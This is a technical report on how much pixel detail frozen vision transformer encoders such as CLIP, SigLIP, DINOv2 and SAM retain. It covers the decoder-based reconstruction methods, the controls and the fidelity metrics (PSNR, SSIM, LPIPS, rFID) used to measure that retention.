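# How much image detail vision transformer encoders retain, and how it depends on input resolution

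## What a vision transformer encoder keeps of an image, and why reconstruct from it

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Research groups train these networks on very large image collections, and others reuse them as encoders with the weights frozen. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, and a second system (a classifier, a segmentation tool, a chatbot that accepts images) works from those vectors alone. If the vectors lack a detail, the second system cannot recover it.

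One way to find out what the vectors contain is to reconstruct the image from them. A researcher trains another network, the decoder, to predict the pixels from the vectors, and compares its output with the original. If the lettering on a shop sign is legible in the output, the vectors very probably carried it. If it is illegible, either the vectors lacked it or the decoder failed to recover it, and telling those two cases apart is much of the difficulty of the subject. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a range of widely used encoders. The version published at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, treats reconstructability as "a proxy for retained information".

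### From pixels to tokens

Nearly all of these encoders follow the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Software first resizes the image to the encoder's input resolution, say 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The encoder cuts the resized image into patches of P by P pixels, lays out each patch as a list of 3P² numbers, and multiplies the list by a trained matrix to get a vector of length D, the encoder's width. It then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch was in the image.

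These vectors, called tokens, then pass through a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. The number of tokens and their width stay the same throughout. The output is a feature tensor with one vector for each patch, arranged in the same grid, but each vector now also contains information from other parts of the image. Many encoders use an extra "class" token or a final pooling layer to condense the whole image into a single pooled embedding.

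An image of H by W pixels, split into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² tokens. Doubling the input resolution in both directions or halving the patch size quadruples the number of tokens. Models are usually named by their size and patch size, so ViT-B/16 is the "base" model with 16-pixel patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the base model 12 blocks and a width of 768, the large model 24 blocks and a width of 1,024, and the huge model 32 blocks and a width of 1,280.

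### Counting what goes in and what comes out

At 224 pixels, ViT-B/16 takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and outputs a 14 × 14 grid of tokens with 768 numbers each, which is also 150,528. Allakhverdov and colleagues use this example. The two counts match at every input resolution, and at 512 pixels both are 786,432.

The ratio of output to input is D/(3P²), where D is the encoder's width and P is the patch size in pixels, so it doesn't depend on resolution. For the base model with 16-pixel patches, the ratio is 1, because D is 768 and 3 × 16² = 768. This seems to be a coincidence, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the base model's width from BERT, a language model that has no patches.

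So a shortage of numbers cannot by itself explain why a ViT-B/16 loses detail. Its first step could be reversible, since a 768 by 768 matrix has an inverse unless it is singular, and anyone who knows the position embeddings can subtract them. The loss must come from the weights that training gives the matrix and the blocks. Counting numbers is also a crude way to measure capacity, because a pixel value usually has one of 256 levels, while a feature is a floating-point number with far finer steps.

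The ratio of output to input numbers depends on the patch size and width. A ViT-B/32 at 224 pixels has a 7 × 7 grid and puts out 37,632 numbers, a quarter of what it takes in. Its first matrix maps the 3,072 numbers in each patch to 768, so many different patches must map to the same vector, and some loss is unavoidable. A base model with 14-pixel patches puts out 1.31 numbers for each one it takes in, so its output size doesn't force any loss. The table lists the versions that matter most in the rest of this report.

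| Encoder | Input (pixels) | Patch | Token grid | Width | Numbers out per number in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | 224 | 16 | 14 × 14 | 768 | 1.00 |
| SigLIP and SigLIP 2, B/16 | 224 to 512 | 16 | 14 × 14 to 32 × 32 | 768 | 1.00 |
| MAE-B | 256 | 16 | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1.00 |
| SAM, base | 1,024 | 16 | 64 × 64 | 768 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-B | 518 | 14 | 37 × 37 | 768 | 1.31 |
| DINOv3-B | varies | 16 | input ÷ 16 | 768 | 1.00 |
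| InternViT-300M | 448 | 14 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1.74 |

When patch sizes differ, encoders can produce the same number of tokens from different input resolutions. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) paired frozen encoders with trained decoders to generate images, and reported 256 tokens for a 256-by-256-pixel image with every encoder. DINOv2's patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so 256 of them cover 224 by 224 pixels, which implies that the image is downsized before encoding.

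### The encoders that recur

**CLIP**, from OpenAI, learns from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training the network to predict which of the N × N possible pairings in a batch of N images and N captions are real. The network compares one pooled embedding per image with one per caption, so the loss does not apply directly to the patch tokens. Allakhverdov and colleagues list CLIP at 224 pixels with 196 tokens, which fits the B/16 version. They also tested four related models from other groups, including EVA-02, which started from weights trained to predict CLIP features at masked patches.

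**SigLIP** uses the same matching task as CLIP with a different loss. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) score every image–caption pair separately as a match or mismatch, whereas CLIP normalises over the whole batch. They trained a B/16 at 224 pixels on the English part of WebLI, a collection of web images with their texts, and later checkpoints go up to 512 pixels.

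**SigLIP 2** (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) adds training tasks that do reach the patch tokens. It attaches a text decoder that reads the unpooled tokens and learns to write captions and locate objects. For the last 20% of training, it adds self-distillation, in which the network learns to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself, and masked prediction, in which it learns to match the copy's outputs at patches hidden from the network.

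Allakhverdov and colleagues built their main comparison on SigLIP and SigLIP 2 because, they say, the two differ only in training objective. This is nearly right, but SigLIP 2 was also trained on multilingual data, and its B/16 model was fine-tuned on a further 4 billion examples that a stronger model helped select. The study's checklist of objectives also does not tick self-distillation for SigLIP 2, although the study's own description of the model includes it and Tschannen and colleagues confirm it. The study gives a parameter count of 93 million, while Tschannen and colleagues give 86 million. An attention-pooling head of this width has about 7 million parameters, which probably explains the difference.

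**MAE**, the masked autoencoder, is the only encoder here trained with a pixel loss. He, Chen and colleagues (*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, 2021) hide about 75% of the patches, feed the rest to the encoder, and train a lightweight decoder to fill in the missing pixels. Allakhverdov and colleagues do not include MAE in their study, but Zheng and colleagues use its base version.

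**SAM**, Meta's Segment Anything Model, outlines objects in response to a click, a box or a rough mask. *Segment Anything* (2023) gives an input size of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and a 64 × 64 grid of tokens. The shorter side of the image is padded, so a 4:3 photograph fills only three quarters of the tokens. The main model in that paper is a ViT-H, but Allakhverdov and colleagues list a width of 768 and 90 million parameters, which suggests they used the smaller ViT-B that Meta also released. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Images?* (2023) lists the ViT-B at 91 million parameters.

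SAM's training started from MAE weights, so segmentation was only the later part of it. After the last transformer block, two convolutions reduce the number of channels to 256. A decoder attached after these convolutions receives a third as many numbers as one attached before them. The listed width of 768 suggests that Allakhverdov and colleagues attached theirs before the convolutions.

***DINOv2*** (2023) trains its encoder without captions. A student network and a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights, receive different crops of one image. The student has to match the teacher's output for the whole image and at individual patches that are masked only for the student. A short final phase raises the resolution to 518 pixels, which gives the 37 × 37 grid. The base model that Allakhverdov and colleagues tested, like the other smaller DINOv2 models, was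 distilled from the largest one with masking switched off.

**DINOv3** scales the same approach to 7 billion parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, describes the smaller models distilled from it, including a ViT-B/16 and a ViT-L/16. Patch features are known to degrade gradually over long training runs. To counter this, Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, introduced Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint. The patch vectors themselves can still change, and *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that matching these similarities does not explicitly constrain whether pixel attributes stay recoverable.

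**InternViT** is Shanghai AI Laboratory's image encoder for its InternVL vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested two 300-million-parameter versions at 448 pixels and classified both as trained by contrastive learning (matching images with captions) and by alignment with a language model. The contrastive training is inherited from earlier models. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mini-InternVL*, started from the weights of a large CLIP model and trained the network to imitate the last layers of a 6-billion-parameter InternViT. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the next stage, in which the encoder and language model train together to predict the next word.

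According to these accounts, a one-word label for an encoder's training objective often misses something that could affect how much pixel detail the encoder keeps. For example, SAM builds on MAE, and InternViT builds on CLIP.

### Present, recoverable, used

"The encoder keeps the text on the sign" can mean at least three things.

Saying that an encoder keeps a detail, such as the text in an image, can mean that the detail is *present*, in the sense that two images differing only in that text give different feature tensors. This is a weak claim, because a difference in the sixth decimal place of one channel would satisfy it. An encoder that never maps two different images to the same tensor keeps everything in this sense.

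Saying that an encoder keeps a detail can mean that the detail is *recoverable*, so that some decoder, trained on particular data, can read it out. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this idea, using the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but a reader without the key learns nothing from them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of allowed predictors, as how much the data improves the best prediction the family can make. For image features, the family would be the decoders a researcher is prepared to train. The comparison with predicting without the features matters because a decoder trained on photographs will make grass green whether or not the features contain the colour. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) adds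 that such estimates assume the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so a figure measured on holiday photos may not hold for scanned invoices.

Keeping a detail can also mean that it is used, so that the downstream system's output depends on it. A detail must be present to be used, but it can be present and easy to recover without affecting the output. In InternVL 2.5, Chen and colleagues reduce the 1,024 tokens of a 448-pixel tile to 256 before they reach the language model. The merging step only stacks neighbouring vectors into longer ones, so it loses nothing. The trained layers after it can leave unused any detail that did not help answer the training questions. A reconstruction from the encoder's output cannot show which details those layers leave unused.

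The data processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If Z₁ is one layer's output for an image X, and the next layer computes Z₂ from Z₁ alone, then I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁), where I is Shannon's mutual information. A later layer therefore cannot hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Likewise, the pooled embedding cannot hold more than the tokens, and the tokens cannot hold more than the resized image. If shrinking a page to 224 pixels erases small print, the encoder cannot recover it from the resized image.

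The inequality concerns only what information is present, so a later layer may well be easier to decode than an earlier one, just as a deciphered message is easier to read than the cipher. It also applies only to a layer as a whole. If the class token holds information at block 7 and passes it to the patch tokens at block 8, the patch tokens taken alone have gained information.

### Who needs to know

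Researchers commonly study what an encoder's features represent, and how, with attention maps and probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from the features. That property has to be chosen in advance. Reconstructing the image from the features can reveal lost information that nobody thought to test for, but the result is less exact.

People who build vision-language models have to pick an encoder, and that choice limits how much image detail the language model can receive. Encoders differ in input resolution, patch size and the number of tokens they pass on. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5, which resizes every image to 336 pixels and passes 576 tokens to the language model, with InternVL3.5, which takes 448 pixels and passes 256. The encoder of *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) accepts images at their original size,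 so the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (2025) compares encoders with patches of 16, 14 and 10 pixels. Each extra token takes more computation, so a builder would like to know whether it adds any detail. Chen and colleagues had a similar concern when they dropped the last three of the 48 layers in the large InternViT, because those layers favoured global alignment with text over local information.

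Researchers in image generation have recently also become interested in how much detail these encoders keep. Zheng and colleagues argue that encoders trained to capture meaning may allow faithful reconstruction if the decoder is trained properly, contrary to what they describe as a widespread belief.

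## Building the decoder that turns features back into pixels

Researchers reconstruct pixels from features in four main ways. They can search for an image that produces the same features, train a network to predict the image, train a chain of small networks that each undo one stage of the encoder, or use the features to steer a generative model. These methods can produce very different pictures from the same features, so anyone who judges an encoder by a reconstruction needs to know how much of the picture came from the method.

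### Searching for an image with matching features

Let f be the frozen encoder, x₀ the original image and h = f(x₀) its feature tensor. The search starts from random pixels x, runs them through the encoder, measures the squared distance between f(x) and h, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces it. Thousands of repetitions bring f(x) closer to h. Very different images can have nearly the same features, and many of them look like static, so the quantity to minimise normally includes a penalty:

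‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x)

R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) credits this approach to Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) and describes it as requiring a lot of computation and being sensitive to the choice of penalty.

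Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, use a variant called a deep image prior. They adjust the weights of an untrained image-generating network instead of the pixels, because the network's architecture already suppresses static. Each search takes 10,000 steps. They avoid pretrained generative models, which could bring in biases from their training data.

One advantage of the search over a trained decoder is that the tester can check whether it worked by comparing f(x) with h at the end. If the two match closely but x still looks different from x₀, the encoder gives two different images almost the same features, so whatever distinguishes the images is lost or survives only in tiny differences between their features. If f(x) and h do not match, the search failed, and the tester can conclude nothing about the encoder.

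Results with CLIP show why the check matters. Onoo and colleagues report that searches from the features of a large CLIP model were unstable and often ended in an image of a single colour, whichever layer they started from. Yet the same study reports accurate recovery from CLIP's lower layers. D'Orazio et al., in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, also list image reconstruction among their results, with CLIP frozen and no pretrained generative decoder. They changed the search to build the image from coarse to fine, start from a more robust initial point, and include a loss term that ties the output to the statistics of natural images, though that term may supply some detail of its own. The single-colour images still look to me like a failure of optimisation, and they are poor evidence that CLIP had lost the image.

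### Training a decoder to predict the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced the search with a trained network in 2016. The researcher runs the encoder over a large set of images, pairs each feature tensor h with its image x, and trains a decoder R to minimise the average of ‖x − R(h)‖². Training takes a long time, but afterwards each reconstruction needs only one pass through the decoder. The method also needs only the features, whereas the search needs gradients through the encoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox applied it to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. According to Rathjens and colleagues' summary, they found that colour and spatial information survived across its layers.

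Allakhverdov and colleagues follow this approach for vision transformers. They freeze the encoder, take its final hidden state (the patch tokens after the last transformer block), and scale each token to unit length to suppress the extreme norms that often occur in CLIP-style features. This scaling discards one number per token, its original length. If an encoder stored contrast in that length, for example, the decoder could not recover it from there.

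The scaled tokens pass through four transformer blocks. Upsampling layers then enlarge the token grid to the size of the image, with residual blocks (small groups of layers whose output is added to their input) interleaved between them. For a SigLIP encoder at 224 pixels, the grid grows from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224. The only training loss is squared error on the pixels.

Allakhverdov and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each encoder, using the same settings every time. They drew 115,000 training images at random from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and reserved another 4,000 for validation. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on a cyclic schedule, with 10 images per device in each batch. Over 40 epochs, each decoder processed about 4.6 million images, counting repeats. Comparing the encoders this way assumes that the settings suit them all about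 equally well, which is not obvious when the same four-block design has to handle 196 tokens from CLIP and 4,096 from SAM.

The choice of inversion method affects how much image detail is recovered. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026), a preprint on convolutional classifiers, inverted the deepest features of the same frozen networks by several methods. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 7.5 on structural similarity (SSIM, here multiplied by 100; higher is better), while Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder scored 15.9. The decoder also scored higher on the other three networks, so the features held at least the detail it recovered, much of which the search had missed.

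Shu's own method scored 41.7, but this number does not measure what the deepest features retain. The method sends a signal backwards through the encoder using the encoder's derivatives, and trains only a scale and an offset for each channel at each stage. Those derivatives depend on the activations that the original image produced at every layer, so information from early layers can reach the reconstructed image without passing through the deepest features.

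### Chaining one small inverse per stage

Training a separate decoder for every layer of interest gets expensive. Rathjens and colleagues instead split the network into stages and train one inverse module for each. If hⱼ is the output of stage j, its module Mⱼ learns to predict the input of that stage by minimising the average of

‖hⱼ₋₁ − Mⱼ(hⱼ)‖²

where h₀ is the image itself. To reconstruct an image from stage 3, the tester applies M₃, then M₂, then M₁. For a network with p parameters in n equal stages, separate decoders that mirror the network need p(n + 1)/2 parameters in total, whereas the modules need only p. The saving in practice depends on the number of stages. For DETR, an object detector with four stages, the modules had 96 million parameters in place of 358 million and cut the training time per epoch from 114 to 51 minutes. A plain vision transformer with two stages saved almost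 no parameters.

The two stages of that vision transformer were the patch embedding (the matrix that turns each patch into a token) and the stack of transformer blocks. The patch embedding of a ViT-B/16 is reversible in principle, but Rathjens and colleagues found that the exact inverse was too sensitive to small errors to be of much use on the approximate tokens from their other module. They trained a small network to invert the embedding instead.

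Chaining also lets errors build up from one module to the next. To measure this effect, Rathjens and colleagues connected the same modules into a single decoder and trained it end to end, from features to pixels. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-by-pixel measure of fidelity in decibels, where higher is better. It also gives the original network's score on the reconstructions: classification accuracy for the first three networks and average precision for DETR.

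| Features decoded | PSNR, chained | PSNR, end to end | Task score, chained | Task score, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, encoder output | 20.2 | 22.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DeiT III, encoder output | 19.7 | 24.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Swin, last stage | 16.0 | 18.2 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| DETR, object-decoder output | 10.9 | 12.3 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

DeiT III has the same architecture as the ViT but a different training procedure, and Swin is a transformer that merges patches as it goes deeper. In the DeiT III row, both decoders use the same features and have the same parts, but the chained version has more than twice the mean squared error of the other. So decoder training can change the result substantially even when the encoder stays the same.

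On Swin and DETR, the chained modules reproduced pixels less accurately than a decoder trained end to end, but their images scored better on recognition. Rathjens and colleagues explain that end-to-end training fills in missing information with grey averages over the dataset, whereas training modules to produce intermediate features pushes them towards plausible content. Similarity measured with CLIP also favours the chain on Swin, by 0.78 to 0.73. CLIP is a useful check because the recognition scores come from the same network whose features the modules learned to predict, which could bias those scores towards the chain.

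### What the loss does with missing detail

Those grey averages follow from the mathematics of squared error. For any decoder R, the expected error splits into two parts:

E‖x − R(h)‖² = E‖x − E[x | h]‖² + E‖E[x | h] − R(h)‖²

E[x | h] is the average of all images compatible with the features h, weighted by how likely each one is. A decoder's mean squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the error that would remain if the decoder output exactly this average. It depends on the encoder and the kind of images tested, and no decoder can reduce it. The second is the mean squared difference between the decoder's output and the average, which is zero only if the two are the same. The measured error is therefore an upper limit on the error caused by information missing from the features.

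The average of many sharp images is usually blurred. Suppose the features record that a shirt has black and white stripes but not where each stripe begins. Each pixel is then equally likely to be 0 (black) or 1 (white). If the decoder outputs 0.5, its squared error is always 0.25. If it outputs 0 or 1, the error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. A flat grey shirt therefore has a lower average error than a guess at the stripes, even though no shirt in the training set looked like that.

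Zheng and colleagues wanted pictures that look right, so they trained the decoder of their representation autoencoder (RAE) on a different loss:

L1 + ω_L · LPIPS + ω_G · λ · GAN

L1 is the absolute pixel error. LPIPS compares the activations that the output and the original produce in another trained network, which makes it more sensitive to texture than a pixel difference. GAN is the adversarial loss, which trains the decoder to produce outputs that a discriminator network can't distinguish from real photographs, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. The other symbols are weights. Grey stripes would let the discriminator identify the output as a reconstruction, so the decoder does better by drawing crisp stripes somewhere, even though the features don't encode their position. The result looks more detailed but may have more wrong pixels. With lettering, the adversarial loss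 can lead the decoder to produce clean characters that were not on the sign.

The RAE decoder is itself a vision transformer that turns each of the encoder's tokens into a square of pixels. By default this square is the same size as the encoder's patch, so the output has the same resolution as the input. When preparing an RAE for image generation, Zheng and colleagues also add noise to the tokens during decoder training, because the tokens that a generative model produces never exactly match those from real images. This could be a drawback when testing the encoder, since a decoder that tolerates noise is less likely to use small differences between tokens, which may carry some fine detail.

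They also tested decoders of three sizes on the features of DINOv2-B, scoring them by rFID, which compares the statistics of a set of reconstructions with those of the originals (lower is better). The base-size decoder reached 0.58 using 22.2 billion operations per image, the large one 0.50 using 78.1 billion, and the extra-large one 0.49 using 106.7 billion. Most of the gain came from going from base to large, which suggests that the extra-large decoder was close to the best this recipe can do with these features.

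The full range, 0.09, is larger than the gap of 0.04 that Zheng and colleagues found between DINOv2-B and SigLIP 2 with the same decoder. If they had used a different decoder size for each encoder, the ranking could have reversed. An adversarial loss complicates the comparison further, because a larger decoder may extract more information from the tokens or may simply be better at inventing realistic texture, and either would improve rFID.

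Generative decoding takes this further. In the usual arrangement, a network predicts a compact code z from the features, and a generative model that someone has already trained turns z into an image. *What Your Features Reveal* (2026) uses this kind of method to attack split networks, in which one machine computes the first layers and sends the features to another. An attacker who intercepts the features tries to recover the image. The paper keeps the decoder of a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses images into codes and expands them again) frozen, and interprets its training as approximately maximising a lower bound on the probability of the image given the features. Such a bound has the general form

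log p(x | h) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | h))

where q is a distribution over codes. The first term is high when the codes reproduce the image, and the second penalises codes that the features do not predict. If h contained no information at all, a generative decoder could still draw a code at random and output a convincing photograph. Sharpness therefore says very little about the encoder here, and only agreement with the original counts.

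A decoder trained with squared error can also invent detail. When Rathjens and colleagues removed the colour from a giraffe and decoded the later stages of DETR, the giraffe came out yellow, which cannot have come from that picture. In another reconstruction, a man with a tie seemed to be wearing a suit that was not in the original. When one answer is much more common than the others in the training images, the average of the images compatible with the features looks like that answer and is fairly sharp.

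### Controls

Because the decoder contributes so much to the reconstruction, a careful test includes controls that separate its contribution from the encoder's. Published studies have run some of these controls.

The simplest baseline is the mean image, the average of the whole dataset, used as the reconstruction of every picture. A decoder trained on squared error can do no better without any features, so a tester can report how much the real decoder improves on it. Rathjens and colleagues found that from DETR's object-decoder stage onwards, their chained modules had a higher error than the mean image, although the reconstructions contained recognisable objects. An ideal decoder could always output the mean image, so the excess error must come from the modules. The end-to-end decoder reduced the mean squared error on the same features from 0.094 to 0.064, so the modules caused at least 0.030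 of the chain's error, or nearly a third.

Training a new decoder on features from the same encoder design with random weights would show how much of the result is due to the architecture. A random ViT-B/16 might do rather well, since its patch embedding would almost certainly be invertible. If it matched SigLIP 2, one could not credit SigLIP 2's training with preserving detail, and would have to attribute another encoder's poorer result to detail its training removed. All the encoders that Allakhverdov and colleagues list are pretrained, as are the three that Zheng and colleagues compare. Shu ran a control that tested only the correction layers, using a pretrained ViT-B/16 and 185 photographs of pets. Reconstructions correlated with the originals at 0.217 when these layers were trained and at 0.009 when they were not.

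Shuffling can test whether and how the decoder uses an image's features. One test trains the decoder on features paired with the wrong images. The decoder should then learn nothing better than the mean image, and an error lower than the mean image's on new images would point to a leak in the set-up. A second test, after normal training, moves one image's tokens to different places in the grid. If the output is scrambled in the same way, each token mostly describes its own patch, but if the output keeps the original order, the tokens carry their positions and the decoder relies on them. Allakhverdov and colleagues describe neither test.

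Training decoders of several sizes shows whether the second part of the error, which comes from the decoder, is still large. If the error keeps falling as the decoder grows, the features hold more than the smaller decoders recovered. Zheng and colleagues did this, as described above. Rathjens and colleagues found that a much larger inverse improved reconstruction from DETR's backbone, its first stage, but saw no such effect for their other modules. Allakhverdov and colleagues report results for only one decoder design, so their study does not show whether a larger decoder would narrow the gaps between encoders.

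As a positive control, Rathjens and colleagues also fine-tuned DETR and the ViT on a mix of reconstruction and the original task, varying the weight of each, and trained decoders alongside. When reconstruction had most of the weight, the decoders produced accurate, detailed images. When it had none, the images were blurry, especially for DETR. A decoder of this design can therefore produce fine detail when the features contain it. The control is imperfect, because fine-tuning may also make the information easier to decode.

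Testing the decoder on images unlike its training set shows how much it relies on what photographs usually contain. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained and tested their decoder on COCO. They warn that it may generalise poorly to features that are rare in its training data, and call this an open question.

Onoo and colleagues tested VGG19, a convolutional network, on images of pure random noise. Once they perturbed the features, their search could not recover the images within its accuracy threshold at any layer. The network may be the cause, but the deep image prior is at least as likely, because it resists noise by design. For natural images, they did measure the prior's contribution by removing the encoder, adding noise directly to the pixels and letting the prior clean up the result. The prior recovered the image up to a distortion of 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no distortion. With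 VGG19's first layer in place, recovery worked up to 0.81, which the prior alone could not explain.

The most informative test of this kind is the recolouring experiment by Rathjens and colleagues. They made a stop sign green and a bus blue, shifted the hues of apples and a bear, and then reconstructed the images from each network's features. In the ViT reconstructions, the false colours survived at every stage tested. A decoder that filled in each object's usual colour would have made the stop sign red, so the green must have come from the features. In the DETR reconstructions, the false colours faded at the encoder and were replaced by the usual ones at later stages. The decoder alone could have caused this change. But when they recoloured whole images and ran the original networks on them, the ViT's accuracy fell and DETR's did not, which supports the view that DETR itself had largely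 stopped using colour.

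## Scoring how close the reconstruction is

People can judge a single reconstruction by eye, but ranking encoders over thousands of photographs requires a numerical score. The usual metrics measure different things, and two of them can rank the same two decoders in opposite orders. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and rFID, a common set in work on representation autoencoders. Allakhverdov and colleagues instead compare another encoder's embeddings of the original and the reconstruction.

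### Pixel error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the two images, and PSNR puts it on a logarithmic scale:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here x is the original, x̂ the reconstruction, N the number of colour values (three per pixel) and 255 the largest value a colour can take. Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by about 3 decibels. The square root of the MSE is a typical error in grey levels and equals 255 × 10^(−PSNR/20).

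*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of 18.93 for a standard RAE, a typical error of about 29 grey levels out of 255. The paper's own version, RAEv2, reaches 27.03, or about 11 grey levels, by adding the outputs of 23 encoder layers, some of which hold finer detail than the last one. The grey-level figures are approximate because papers often average the PSNR of single images rather than the error itself. PSNR also squares the errors, so a few large ones along edges count for more than many small ones in a clear sky.

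PSNR weights every pixel equally, so it is a poor measure of errors in small details that matter to people. If the lettering on a sign covers 0.5% of a picture and every pixel of it is wrong by 100 grey levels, that adds 50 to the MSE. Brightening the whole picture by 7 grey levels, which few people would notice, adds 49.

### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and averages the result over the image. For one window,

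SSIM = (2μμ̂ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂))

where μ and μ̂ are the mean values in the original and the reconstruction, σ² and σ̂² their variances, κ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Blur lowers the score sharply because it removes variance, while a slight overall brightening hardly changes it. Many implementations convert the image to grey first, and those cannot register a change of hue.

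PSNR and SSIM differ on the striped shirt from the previous section, where the decoder cannot determine the position of the stripes. Flat grey has half the average squared error of a guess at the stripes, so its PSNR is 3 decibels higher. Its SSIM is about 0 because grey has no variance. A guess has an SSIM of about 1 if the stripes land correctly and about −1 if black and white are swapped, so it also averages about 0.

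LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a trained network and compares the activations:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(x̂)ₚ)‖²

φₗ(x)ₚ is the activation vector of layer l at position p, scaled to unit length, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width. The weights wₗ come from people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Lower is better. Texture that looks right costs little even if individual pixels are wrong, so crisp stripes in the wrong place would probably beat the grey shirt. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *TokBench*, warn that scores of this kind become unreliable on images unlike those the network was trained on.

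An LPIPS score also depends on the network and pixel scaling used to compute it. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap* uses the VGG network with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, and scores from a different network are not comparable. RAE decoders train directly on LPIPS, so they have an advantage on it over the decoders of Allakhverdov and colleagues, which train on squared error and therefore have an advantage on PSNR.

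### rFID compares sets of images

To compute rFID, a tester passes all the originals through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. The tester does the same for the reconstructions, giving μ̂ and Σ̂, and then computes

rFID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nothing in the formula pairs a reconstruction with its original. If a faulty decoder returned each photograph in the test set once, but always for the wrong input, its rFID would be a perfect 0.

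The distance also depends on the number of images. Zheng and colleagues report 0.49 for an RAE built on DINOv2-B, using the ImageNet validation set. *Self-Reconstruction Dynamics for Autoencoder Reconstruction Refinement* (Iyatomi, 2026) reports 3.91 for a DINOv2-based RAE on 5,000 images from a 100-class subset. Much of that difference probably comes from the sample size, since estimating a large covariance matrix from few images inflates the distance.

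The standard RAE, whose typical error is 29 grey levels, has an rFID of 0.60, slightly better than the 0.62 that Zheng and colleagues report for SD-VAE, a widely used image compressor whose encoder was trained for reconstruction. Judged by rFID alone, the RAE seems to keep detail about as well as a dedicated compressor, but its PSNR shows that individual reconstructions are not very close to the originals.

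The table's figures come from Singh and colleagues, and the typical error is calculated from PSNR. The table includes *DINO-Tok* (2025), another autoencoder built on DINO features. *DINO-Tok* reports LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM to complement rFID.

| Autoencoder | PSNR (higher is better) | Typical error, grey levels | rFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAE | 18.93 | 29 | 0.60 |
| RAEv2, 7 layers added | 22.57 | 19 | 0.29 |
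| RAEv2, 23 layers added | 27.03 | 11 | 0.18 |
| DINO-Tok | 28.54 | 10 | 0.32 |

By rFID, the seven-layer RAEv2 is slightly ahead of DINO-Tok. By PSNR it is 6 decibels behind, with about twice the typical error.

All of these scores depend on the decoder as well as the encoder. When Singh and colleagues trained the decoder of the 23-layer RAEv2 for longer and on more data, with the encoder still frozen, PSNR rose from 27.04 to 29.13 and SSIM from 0.806 to 0.863. LPIPS fell from 0.087 to 0.065 and rFID from 0.185 to 0.158. The features were the same in both runs, so the first decoder's PSNR was at least 2 decibels below what could be recovered from them.

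### Accuracy against realism

The disagreement between PSNR and rFID has a mathematical basis. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), Blau and Michaeli define *distortion* as a restored image's distance from the original, and *perceptual quality* as how closely the statistics of restored images match those of natural ones. They find that, beyond a certain point, no method can improve one without worsening the other. This holds for every measure of distortion, so replacing MSE with SSIM does not remove the conflict.

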